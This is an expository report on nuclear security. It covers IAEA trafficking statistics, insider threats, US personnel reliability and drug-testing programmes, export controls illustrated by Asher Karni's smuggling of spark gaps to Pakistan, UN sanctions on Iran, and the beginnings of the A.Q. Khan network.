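The IAEA keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control, to which 145 states report voluntarily. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases.

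Very few of these incidents are related to bombs. Most of the stolen or lost items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine. Only 14% of incidents involved nuclear material, and 359, or about 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA (2019) counted fourteen incidents of trafficking in HEU or plutonium up to the end of 2018 and four more of unclear intent, excluding small plutonium sources such as those in smoke detectors. Most involved only grams. The IAEA dates the last seizure of kilograms to 1994, though Potter and Sokova list one of 1.7 kg in Moscow in June 1995.

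The IAEA's database is incomplete. Potter and Sokova list eighteen significant cases from 1992 to 2001, and six of them, including the Podolsk case, are missing from it. The IAEA's total for stolen and recovered highly enriched uranium and plutonium from 1993 to 2001 was 8.73 kg, while a Stanford University database had over 40 kg.

But the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Potter and Sokova reach a similar total, and 18.5 kg of it comes from an alleged plot by workers at a nuclear site in Russia's Chelyabinsk region. The security service said it had foiled the plot in 1998, but some Russian researchers suspect that the service's local branch invented it to impress headquarters.

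### How the cases came to light

Potter and Sokova also record how the authorities recovered the material or learned of the theft. Their eighteen cases break down as follows.

| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| Arrest, with no sting or tip mentioned | 6 |
| Undercover agents in a sting | 3 |
| Informant or anonymous tip | 2 |
| Police work on an unrelated matter | 2 |
| Security forces foiled the theft or caught the thieves the same day | 2 |
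| Customs search | 1 |
| Discovery in a bank vault | 1 |
| Comparison with an earlier inventory | 1 |

Stings were probably more common than the table suggests, because Potter and Sokova also write that most buyers in the early cases were undercover agents.

An inventory check revealed only one of the losses, at a physics institute in Sukhumi, in Georgia's breakaway region of Abkhazia. Civil conflict had kept inspectors out. When Russian inspectors returned in 1997, they could not find about 2 kg of HEU listed in the 1992 inventory. By then it could have been missing for five years, and Potter and Sokova could not establish where it went.

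In the other seventeen cases, people caught the thief or found the material by chance. Many of the thieves were amateurs who had no buyer and gave themselves away by looking for one.

### Are insiders the main danger?

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan think insiders are perhaps the most serious threat to nuclear security. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), they report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They infer that insiders were behind the other thefts too, because those thieves took loose material without anyone noticing it was missing.

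The inference is reasonable, but it is needed in many cases. In twelve of Potter and Sokova's eighteen cases, investigators have not confirmed which plant the material came from, let alone who took it. Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials* points out that nearly all the known seizures seem to trace back to plants that process HEU or plutonium in bulk. This supports the inference, because workers there handle powders and liquids every day and can easily remove a little at a time.

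A bigger problem is that researchers can count only discovered thefts. Their sample probably includes thieves who tried to find a buyer in Moscow, but it may miss those who already had one. There are signs of such undiscovered thefts. The Center for Public Integrity reports that authorities outside Russia have seized HEU in identical packaging three times since 1999, and that nobody in the West knows exactly who holds the stock it came from.

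This bias probably makes the insider share look too low. Staff would notice an armed raid on a nuclear store at once, even if their government kept it quiet. An employee's theft may leave no trace except a slightly larger loss in the accounts, so the thefts missing from the record are more likely to be by insiders.

Transport is a possible exception, because outsiders can steal a shipment without entering a plant. Nearly 70% of the thefts reported to the IAEA in the past decade happened in transit, though again these mostly involved industrial and medical sources. In 2001 a Russian official described a serious case in which the amount of nuclear material a plant received did not match the shipping document. Someone could have stolen material on the way, stolen it at the sending plant and forged the document, or made a mistake.

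Insiders may not be the greatest danger, even if they commit most thefts. The known thieves mostly wanted money and took far too little for a bomb. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (2018), Bunn and Sagan say they know of no case in which jihadists actively recruited a nuclear insider. A successful armed raid could yield much more material in one night. Guards and fences may be why no such raid is known, so cutting them because the known thieves were employees could be a serious mistake.

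## Screening and monitoring people with nuclear access

Nobody was monitoring the man who weighed the uranium at Podolsk. American nuclear employers must investigate anyone with comparable access and keep monitoring them for as long as they stay in the job.

Screening in the United States began as a way to protect secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate people's character, associations and loyalty before they could see restricted information about atomic weapons. Earlier vetting had failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, from working at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and giving the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British security officers had cleared him despite reports of his communism, and the Americans relied on that clearance. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, his case helped persuade both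 governments to tighten their checks. Britain soon introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators looked into an official's background instead of just searching existing files for damaging information.

Fuchs was stable and very good at his job, so the relevant check was of his loyalty. But loyal people can become dangerous too, and nuclear work may make this more likely. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1986), a physician at Stanford, described missile crews who spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground bunkers, and submarine crews who lived for months on an 18-hour day to which the body cannot adjust. Screening at entry cannot catch problems that start later, and Abrams cited a finding that the navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric trouble when they were first assigned.

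### One sailor in the Pentagon's programme

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who handle nuclear weapons, the systems that command them, or fissile material held by the military. The department's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022), sets out the rules.

A fire-control technician on a navy missile submarine helps operate the equipment that launches the missiles. This is a "critical" position because it combines access with technical knowledge. A crane operator who moves weapons but doesn't know how they work has a "controlled" position, and the ship's cook needs no certification.

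The sailor needs a background investigation less than five years old and sufficient for a Top Secret clearance. Medical staff review her health records, including any mental health treatment. An officer called the certifying official reads her personnel file and interviews her in person. She takes a drug test and must show that she can learn the work. If the official is satisfied, he or she certifies the sailor in writing.

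In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1991) urged the department to have a physician examine every candidate and to use standard psychological tests. The manual still requires neither. Medical staff must evaluate a candidate themselves only if the candidate's records are inadequate.

Once certified, the sailor has little privacy from her superiors. She agrees to let them see her medical, police, employment and credit records. The certifying official has to observe her often, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Some people in command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests. The sailor must report anything she notices that might make her or anyone else in the programme unreliable.

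If she is involved in a drink-driving incident, the official has to suspend her from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. She may return if the problem clears up. If the official decides she no longer meets the standard, the official decertifies her. She gets the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision. If the senior official agrees, the decertification stays on her permanent record. She can still be reinstated, but after an alcohol disorder this requires intensive treatment and a year of aftercare.

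Little of this requires proof, and the certifying official's "loss of confidence" in the sailor is enough to end her certification. That is harsh, but requiring more proof had caused trouble before. Abrams (1986) describes a drug ring in an army missile battalion whose leaders said that 125 others in the unit used drugs. Twenty-three people in the PRP kept their certification because there was no hard evidence against them.

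A bigger weakness is that everyone has a reason to keep quiet. The sailor may lose her post if she admits to depression, her friends know this when they decide whether to report her, and her commander would have to replace her if she left. Abrams recounts that a company commander at another army missile site spent three months ignoring a subordinate's request for a drug detection programme, knowing that replacements were unlikely.

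### The two-person rule

Even a certified person is not supposed to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Two missile officers, for example, have to turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

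The two-person rule helps enormously if the two people's failings are independent. If one person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon, both members of a randomly chosen pair would do so about once in a million. But colleagues' failings are not independent. Colleagues share bosses, grievances and sometimes drugs, and at Chelyabinsk-70 the storekeeper and the engineer stole together. The PRP manual forbids one risky combination, a team of two people whose background investigations are both unfinished.

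The rule also means fewer people need screening. Under the manual, a visitor does not count as having access if a certified person who could spot an unauthorised act is watching.

### The Energy Department's annual review

The Energy Department's laboratories and plants design, build and dismantle the weapons. The department's own scheme, the *Human Reliability Program* (HRP) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers employees and contractors who have access to the most sensitive quantities of fissile material, work with nuclear explosives, or know the weak points in the protection of shipments.

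HRP certification lasts a year. To renew it, a worker needs a supervisor's review, a medical examination, an interview with a psychologist, a manager's recommendation and a new review of the security file. According to the Department of Energy's guide for employees, workers must also take a psychological test every third year, and at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every twelve months. People who handle nuclear explosives may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Anyone who has been off sick for five days in a row needs a medical recommendation before returning to work.

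A supervisor with good reason to doubt a worker's reliability must remove them from Human Reliability Program (HRP) duties at once and keep them out of the work area, even under escort. The removal does not by itself affect pay, and a worker who loses certification can ask for a hearing. But under the regulation, any doubt about eligibility counts against the worker.

The regulation also treats monitoring people as a supplement to physical and administrative controls. It defines access partly as the opportunity to steal or tamper with material "in spite of any controls" meant to prevent this. Managers who want to add a job outside the standard categories must first consider whether tighter controls would make that unnecessary, and adopt them if practicable.

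Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this screening and monitoring works. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024) is an audit of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the public cannot read it because it contains controlled nuclear information. In its published recommendations, the office calls for a review of possible gaps in access controls at K-Area, where the site stores plutonium.

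### Civilian power plants

Fuel at American power reactors is far below weapons grade, so the main worries there are sabotage and accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires operators to check a worker's identity, employment history, credit and criminal record, and to arrange a psychological assessment, before letting the worker enter unescorted. Its "fitness for duty" rules cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue.

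The plants carried out 127,785 drug and alcohol tests in 2003, of which 0.86% were positive, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Only 132 of the 49,402 random tests (0.27%) were positive. Since plants had to test about half their workforce at random each year, the rules must have covered roughly 100,000 people.

Tests prompted by a specific cause, such as odd behaviour, produced 126 positives from 1,052 tests. Random testing took 47 times as many tests to find about the same number of people. Relying on alert colleagues and supervisors seems to be a much more efficient way to detect drug and alcohol use, although random tests may also deter it.

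The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023) gives a draft count of 264 known attempts to cheat on drug tests in 2022, nearly 30% of all drug-testing violations. The count excludes undetected attempts. Contractors made about 94% of the known attempts, and about three quarters were caught in tests given before the person had access. Anyone caught is permanently barred from unescorted entry.

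*Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) found that nuclear workers tested positive at rates similar to those of American transport workers, whom the government also tests. This part of the monitoring is ordinary industrial safety practice, and millions of people outside the nuclear industry are subject to it.

### Sixteen years of removals

Recent headcounts for the PRP and HRP are hard to find, although the military services still have to report their numbers to the Pentagon every year. The best public record of removals is an old one that Abrams (1991) compiled from Defense Department returns. In 1975 the department decertified 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the PRP (4.3%), and in 1990 it decertified 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9%). The programme had shrunk largely because there were fewer weapons at fewer sites and alarms had replaced some guards.

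| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

These add up to 66,133, as do the yearly figures. The total that Abrams prints, 66,503, is probably a misprint.

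Abrams attributed most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, and found no evidence that it fell because supervisors had become lax. Surveys support the drug policy explanation: nearly 40% of military personnel aged 18 to 25 said in 1980 that they had used drugs in the past month, compared with less than 14% in 1985.

*Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a profile of one of the HRP's predecessors at the Energy Department from 1992 to 2000, reports that generally less than 5% of removals each year involved doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most people left the programme because they retired, their paperwork was late or their job had changed. The 5% is a share of removals, while the Pentagon's 2.9% is a share of everyone in the programme, so the two figures cannot be used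 to judge which department had the more reliable staff.

### Bangor and Malmstrom

Around 1990, the Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and 1,024 people certified to handle them. In twelve months, four men with links to the base killed themselves or others. All four had been certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), according to Abrams (1991).

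In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. In the weeks before, he had spoken of suicide, stuck a needle and thread into his arms and said he was the reincarnation of a soldier who had died in Vietnam. In July Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, and then shot himself dead.

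The killings alone do not prove that the screening was poor. The American murder rate was then about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so an average group of Americans as large as the whole PRP would have included about seven killers a year. The navy's review of Metcalf's records reportedly found no problems with his screening, and perhaps nobody could have predicted what he did.

The programme relied on colleagues to report warning signs, and the warnings they didn't pass on are more damaging. Jelly would have lost his certification if someone had reported his behaviour. Investigators learned afterwards that Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

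Colleagues also kept quiet at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, in much larger numbers. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers there had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It soon implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, for cheating or for knowing about it and saying nothing. Investigators found the cheating by chance during a drug investigation. Launch officers hold critical positions, and the two-person rule depends on each officer being willing to challenge the other.

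### What the counts can show

As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever detonated or launched a nuclear weapon without authority, but this doesn't show that screening is the reason. Nor does it follow that each of the tens of thousands of decertifications averted a danger.

The removal rate is the product of two unknowns:

removal rate = share of people who are unsuitable × share of those whom supervisors detect

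A removal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of people were unsuitable and supervisors found them all, or that 30% were unsuitable and supervisors found a tenth of them. The 1,900 people removed in 1990 were counted over the whole year, and some were removed for poor attitude or negligence. The figure therefore doesn't support the inference in Abrams (1991) that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time.

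The absence of unauthorised detonations is also weaker evidence for screening than it looks. If such detonations happened at random, once every 27 years on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none between 1945 and 2026. Coded locks, armed guards and the two-person rule were in place for much of that time, and nobody can separate their effect from that of screening.

The counts show that initial vetting was not enough. All 66,133 people had passed it before their superiors judged them unfit. Even if many of those judgements were too strict, a programme that stopped at the background check would have left all of these people in place, including nearly 20,000 removed for drugs. Continuous monitoring probably reduced the risk, but these figures cannot show by how much.

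### Russia and Pakistan

Less is public about other countries. Abrams could find no written Soviet guidelines on nuclear personnel in 1991, but thought that screening like the PRP was probably in place. Soviet commanders chose recruits by their dossiers, looking for intelligence and "sound" politics. They also selected by ethnicity. Russians were barely half the Soviet population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. After the Soviet collapse, the United States supplied drug- and alcohol-testing equipment to the Russian forces that guard warheads. It is unclear how Russia uses such methods today.

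Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the country's arsenal, says it has reliability programmes for both soldiers and civilian scientists. Officials have described periodic background checks by several intelligence agencies, but outsiders have no figures on how many people have been removed, which would help them judge the checks. Even a programme that worked as described would have missed the two Pakistani scientists who met bin Laden in 2001 if it screened only current staff, because both had already retired.

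### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Following an order that President Trump signed in April 2025, the US Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule in May 2026 that puts expiry dates on many of its regulations, including those for the HRP. Most would lapse after one year unless the department renewed them, but the HRP regulations got five years because of the programme's role in protecting nuclear sites and materials. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections.

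In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed halving random drug and alcohol testing for most permanent employees of power plants, from 50% to 25% of the workforce a year. Reactor operators, guards and others with critical duties would stay at 50%. The law firm Pillsbury notes that contractors, who test positive two to three times as often as permanent staff, would also stay at 50%. Plants could also choose saliva tests for everyone. People usually cheat on urine tests by bringing in someone else's urine or a synthetic substitute, and cheating is much harder with saliva because the tester can watch the sample being given.

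The commission justifies the cut with about 35 years of test data, in which permanent employees had low positive rates. But those employees knew they could be randomly tested at any time, which may be one reason the rates were low. If each selection is independent, an employee's chance of going a year without a random test would rise from about 61% to 78%. Testing less often would probably miss few drug users directly, because so few permanent employees test positive now. It is harder to predict how many more employees would risk using drugs if they were less likely to be tested.

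## Export controls: licensing goods by checking buyers

Employers can screen the people who already have access to nuclear material, but officials who license nuclear exports have to judge strangers, usually abroad, who want to buy equipment for making or detonating it.

A triggered spark gap is a high-voltage switch. Hospitals use it in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves, but bomb-makers can use it to fire the detonators of a nuclear weapon. Officials can't tell the intended use by examining the switch, so they have to ask who is buying it and whether to believe them. Export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how out of a country, therefore become checks on people whenever the goods also have innocent uses.

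### How ordinary goods got onto the lists

The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing fissile material, unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not list the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list, which they published in 1974. Exporters call it a trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. Most of the items, such as reactor vessels and reprocessing equipment, had few non-nuclear uses, so a supplier mainly needed to know whether the buyer's government would accept inspectors.

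India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met the following year and included France, which had not yet joined the NPT. The group's 1978 guidelines urged members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even under safeguards.

Iraq's secret programme relied heavily on goods outside these lists, such as machine tools and electronics, many of which Western companies had sold to it legally. In 1992 the group adopted a second list, of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Governments could not ban all sales of these goods without harming hospitals and factories, so they had to distinguish between buyers.

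Members of the group are supposed to report the dual-use sales they refuse, which helps other members spot a buyer who then tries another country. But American congressional auditors found in 2002 that 45 to 65% of refusals went unreported, according to Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005).

These rules applied to governments, and a private dealer had to obey only the laws of the countries where he did business. In April 2004, soon after the Khan network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member, including those outside the NPT, to tighten its export controls and, as the Carnegie Endowment put it, to "criminalize proliferation activities by individuals and corporations". Each state writes its own law and decides how strictly to enforce it.

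### One application, step by step

Suppose a clinic in Islamabad orders spark gaps from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer first looks up the product on the US government's control list. Triggered spark gaps are on it if they react within 15 microseconds and can carry a peak current of at least 500 amps. Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the destination, and spark gaps sent to Pakistan need one.

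The manufacturer then applies to the Commerce Department, saying what the goods are for and naming the buyer, any middlemen and the end user. The end user may have to sign a statement. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. They might ask whether the clinic exists, whether it owns a lithotripter and why it wants so many switches.

Officials and the manufacturer also check the names against lists of people and organisations. The Denied Persons List names those the department has barred from American exports, often after a conviction. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals who need a licence even for goods that other buyers can get without one.

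A buyer on the Entity List can get around it by setting up a new company. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed buyers, so exporters would have had to find out who owned their customers. According to JD Supra's *Export Controls & Sanctions*, industry objected strongly, and in November the department suspended the rule for a year.

A slightly slower switch would fall outside the technical definition, but under a "catch-all" rule the manufacturer would still need a licence if it knew the switch was for a nuclear weapon. "Knowing" includes being aware that this is highly probable, and a company cannot escape the rule by deliberately not asking. Its sales staff therefore have to look for warning signs, such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for or whose business has no use for it.

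The department's licensing agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. In the 2025 fiscal year it made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, 54 of them before the goods shipped. With roughly one check before shipment for every 560 applications, officials must judge nearly all buyers without first visiting them.

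The other 1,786 checks came after shipment. An American officer, often from an embassy, visits the buyer and looks for the goods. The officer may find them in proper use, find a violation, or be unable to tell, perhaps because nobody can locate the buyer. Specialists in Washington are supposed to add buyers who fail to a watch list, including those the officer could not check.

This follow-up is unreliable. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that officials had selected in China and Hong Kong over five years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and another 76 had stayed open past their deadlines, half of these for more than a year. The bureau's managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, the specialists had failed to put Chinese parties with bad results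 on the watch list.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also reports 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in those years, or one selected check for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes the checking look sparser than it is, because the total includes many kinds of goods that nobody would want to inspect.

### Asher Karni's spark gaps

Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town who had spent years buying electronics for South African customers, bought controlled American goods for Pakistan without applying for a licence. In 2002 Humayun Khan, an Islamabad businessman unrelated to A.Q. Khan, asked him for oscilloscopes, which display fast electrical signals and can be used in nuclear weapons testing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) reports that Khan told Karni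 about the licence requirement and warned him to hide the destination. During 2003 Karni bought three oscilloscopes in the United States and diverted them through South Africa to Pakistan.

In June 2003 Khan asked Karni for spark gaps made by PerkinElmer, an American company. PerkinElmer's French sales agent told Karni that he would need an American licence and would have to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni turned the order down. Five days later Khan wrote that the need was "genuinely medical" and asked him to try another source. Karni answered "WILL DO" nine hours later, according to Mother Jones.

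This time Karni used a broker in New Jersey, who ordered 200 spark gaps from within the United States for shipment to South Africa. The trade rules required a licence to ship spark gaps to Pakistan, but not to ship them to South Africa for medical use. Karni's office named a hospital in Soweto as the end user. The hospital had no lithotripter at the time, and PerkinElmer's customers usually ordered only five or six spark gaps.

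When the shipper also asked who the end user was, Karni invented a company and a contact there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks*. The company's only employee was Karni's assistant, who said the contact was "away on business".

But in July an anonymous informant in South Africa had told American agents about the order. PerkinElmer agreed to disable the spark gaps and deliver them. Agents tracked the first 66, which reached Cape Town on 6 October and then went through Dubai to Islamabad, arriving on 21 October. On 11 December American agents searched the broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's. Karni then flew to Denver with his family for a skiing holiday, and agents arrested him at the airport on 1 January 2004.

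Karni pleaded guilty to five felonies. The sentencing guidelines called for 87 to 108 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 because he had cooperated with investigators. Prosecutors also charged Humayun Khan, who could have faced up to 35 years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005). Khan was in Pakistan, and American investigators had complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that the State Department would not let them go there to interview him, for fear of offending an ally.

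Licensing officials had no chance to reject a Pakistani buyer, because nobody told them about one. Seema Gahlaut, who studied export controls at the University of Georgia, thought there was a "fifty-fifty chance" that the deals would have stayed hidden without the informant. Her estimate is only a guess, but the government's account of the investigation starts with the informant's tip.

Nobody has publicly identified the informant, who knew Karni's plans in detail and may have been reading his e-mails. Karni was then in a legal dispute with a former employer that had fired him for competing with it. The employer's lawyer told Mother Jones that he would like to think the tip came from the company.

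The prosecution still depended on export law, which made the deal a crime in the United States. Mother Jones reports that no South African law prohibited Karni from exporting the spark gaps. American prosecutors might therefore have struggled to extradite him if he had stayed in Cape Town.

### Sanctions on named people

A licence check starts when somebody tries to buy something, but governments can also restrict people in advance. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered its members to freeze the assets of named people and organisations in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. It added more names in 2007 and imposed travel bans in 2008, according to the law firm HFW. The names included scientists, officials and companies.

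To apply an asset freeze, banks check their customers against the list and block the accounts of anyone who matches. Border officers check travelers in a similar way to enforce a travel ban. The Council can list someone without a trial, so these measures can apply to people who have not been charged with a crime.

The Council lifted the measures under the 2015 nuclear deal, which allowed for their return if Iran broke its commitments. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) reports that France, Germany and Britain started that process in August 2025, and the sanctions came back at midnight GMT on 28 September. The restored list had 43 individuals and 78 entities, according to FIU Sri Lanka's *UNSCR 2231 Update Notice*. All of the entries dated from before July 2015, so they were more than ten years old when the list returned. The UK sanctioned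 more than 70 Iranian people and organisations on 29 September, and later separately reapplied 121 designations (UK government, 2025).

Afghanistan International's *UN Sanctions On Iran Reimposed After Decade As Snapback Mechanism Takes Effect* reports that Russia and China had tried to delay the sanctions and that the Russian foreign minister called them "illegal". A government that considers the sanctions illegal is unlikely to make its banks freeze assets under them.

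The effect of an asset freeze also depends on a person's work. An engineer who lives in Iran, earns rials and never travels loses very little. A trader who buys parts abroad needs foreign banks, and may have to work through someone who is not on the list.

### Recent enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that American investigations led to 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year. The bureau also barred 29 convicted parties from American exports that year. Indictments rose from 112 in calendar year 2024 to 162 in calendar year 2025.

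Few of these cases have an obvious connection to nuclear weapons. Of the 63 convictions that the bureau lists individually (courts sealed the other two), 28 concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition. Three people had helped send oscilloscopes and spectrum analysers to Russia, equipment similar to what Karni was selling.

The case with the clearest nuclear connection is that of Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sold chip-design technology to Chinese buyers on the Entity List. The bureau calls those buyers critical to China's nuclear weapons modernisation. Cadence paid about $78 million of the $84 million in criminal fines for the year, so the total is a poor measure of enforcement in general.

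In June 2026, American agents arrested Jamshid Ghomi, a dual US-Iranian national who runs an Iranian technology company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge*. According to Iran Watch's summary of the allegations, Ghomi made more than 400 purchases of computer-networking equipment through eBay and PayPal accounts from 2011 to 2015, and later arranged to smuggle more than 250 tonnes of it into Iran through Dubai. His company allegedly supplied Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2017 to 2023. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. If they are true, a nuclear agency under heavy sanctions obtained ordinary American office technology for years.

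### What the controls achieved

Some scholars expected export controls to become useless. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) argued that developing countries were learning to make nuclear and missile technology themselves and trade it with one another, as Pakistan and North Korea seemed to have done. If this continued, developing countries would no longer need Western suppliers, and Western licences would be "moot".

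Later prosecutions suggest that Pakistan, at least, still needed those suppliers. The Washington Times (2012) reports that Nadeem Akhtar used his American company as a front to send nuclear-related goods to Pakistan between 2005 and 2010. Chicago executive Obaidullah Syed went to prison for illegally exporting computer equipment to a Pakistani nuclear research agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Tech Executive Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*.

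In March 2025 American agents arrested Mohammad Jawaid Aziz, whom prosecutors accuse of using a company in Canada to buy goods for Pakistan's nuclear, missile and drone programmes from 2003 to 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Pakistani-Canadian National Arrested* (2025) alleges that he hid the real buyers behind front companies and sent goods through third countries. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

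The controls evidently inconvenienced Pakistan, which would hardly have needed such middlemen if it could have bought everything openly or from friendly countries. But they also let some purchases through, and if the charges against Aziz are true, his network lasted sixteen years. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, one reason is that some of the most successful networks buy inside the supplier country and claim that the goods will stay there, so the seller sees no export to license.

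Buying through smugglers may add little to the buyer's cost. Karni expected a profit of about $80,000 on 200 spark gaps, or $400 each, which is almost nothing to a government building nuclear weapons. The delay was more significant. Khan asked for the spark gaps in June, and the first ones arrived in late October and did not work. A government that buys through smugglers has to test what it gets and may not find every fault.

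The searches in the case also produced e-mails and documents that led investigators to other deals. This is a benefit of making such trade illegal, even when licensing checks fail to detect it.

Controls can work much better when inspectors have access to the buyer. In the 1990s Iraq's health ministry asked for small numbers of spark gaps for its hospitals. An agency spokesman told Mother Jones that the IAEA checked how the hospitals used every one, and that Iraq had to return the old one to get a new one. But the agency was watching a few devices in a defeated country under UN sanctions, and no exporter has that kind of access to ordinary customers.

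Nobody can calculate how many bombs export controls have prevented, or even how much they have slowed a typical programme, because nobody knows how fast the programme would have gone without them. Enforcement statistics do not help much, because a rise in indictments may reflect more smuggling or more investigators. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

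The statistics also leave out people who give up when a supplier asks about a licence. Karni gave up in June 2003, but resumed five days later after Khan wrote to him again. If Khan had not written, the licence requirement would have stopped the sale, and probably no government would have known about it.

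## How intelligence services exposed the A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold governments centrifuges for enriching uranium, the drawings for making more of them and, in at least one case, a bomb design. Inspectors and licensing officials mostly missed this trade, which ran from 1987 until 2003. American and British spies broke up the network by recruiting people inside it, but some journalists who have studied the case think the spies waited far too long.

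### Khan in the Netherlands

Khan came to Europe as a student and earned a doctorate in Belgium in 1972. That May he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a joint European enrichment company. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week. His employers let him visit many times, even though he had no clearance.

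Four months after India's nuclear test of May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year he got the job of translating papers on two advanced German centrifuges, with 16 days of unsupervised access to them. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, by which time the Dutch authorities were worried about him. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

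Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on the state's treatment of Veerman, accepts that he phoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year to report a foreign colleague, and phoned again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. Veerman set out his suspicions in detail in September 1976, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, present. Khan had been gone for nine months by then. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, and the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his warnings were part of the reason.

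Veerman had gone through a security check before he could see information about centrifuges, and was surprised that Khan could see it too. FDO therefore had a screening system and an alert colleague, the two things American reliability programmes depend on, but its managers made little use of either.

### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let him go?

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said on the radio in 2005 that the Netherlands had held back from acting against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about what he was doing (Expatica, *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go*, 2005).

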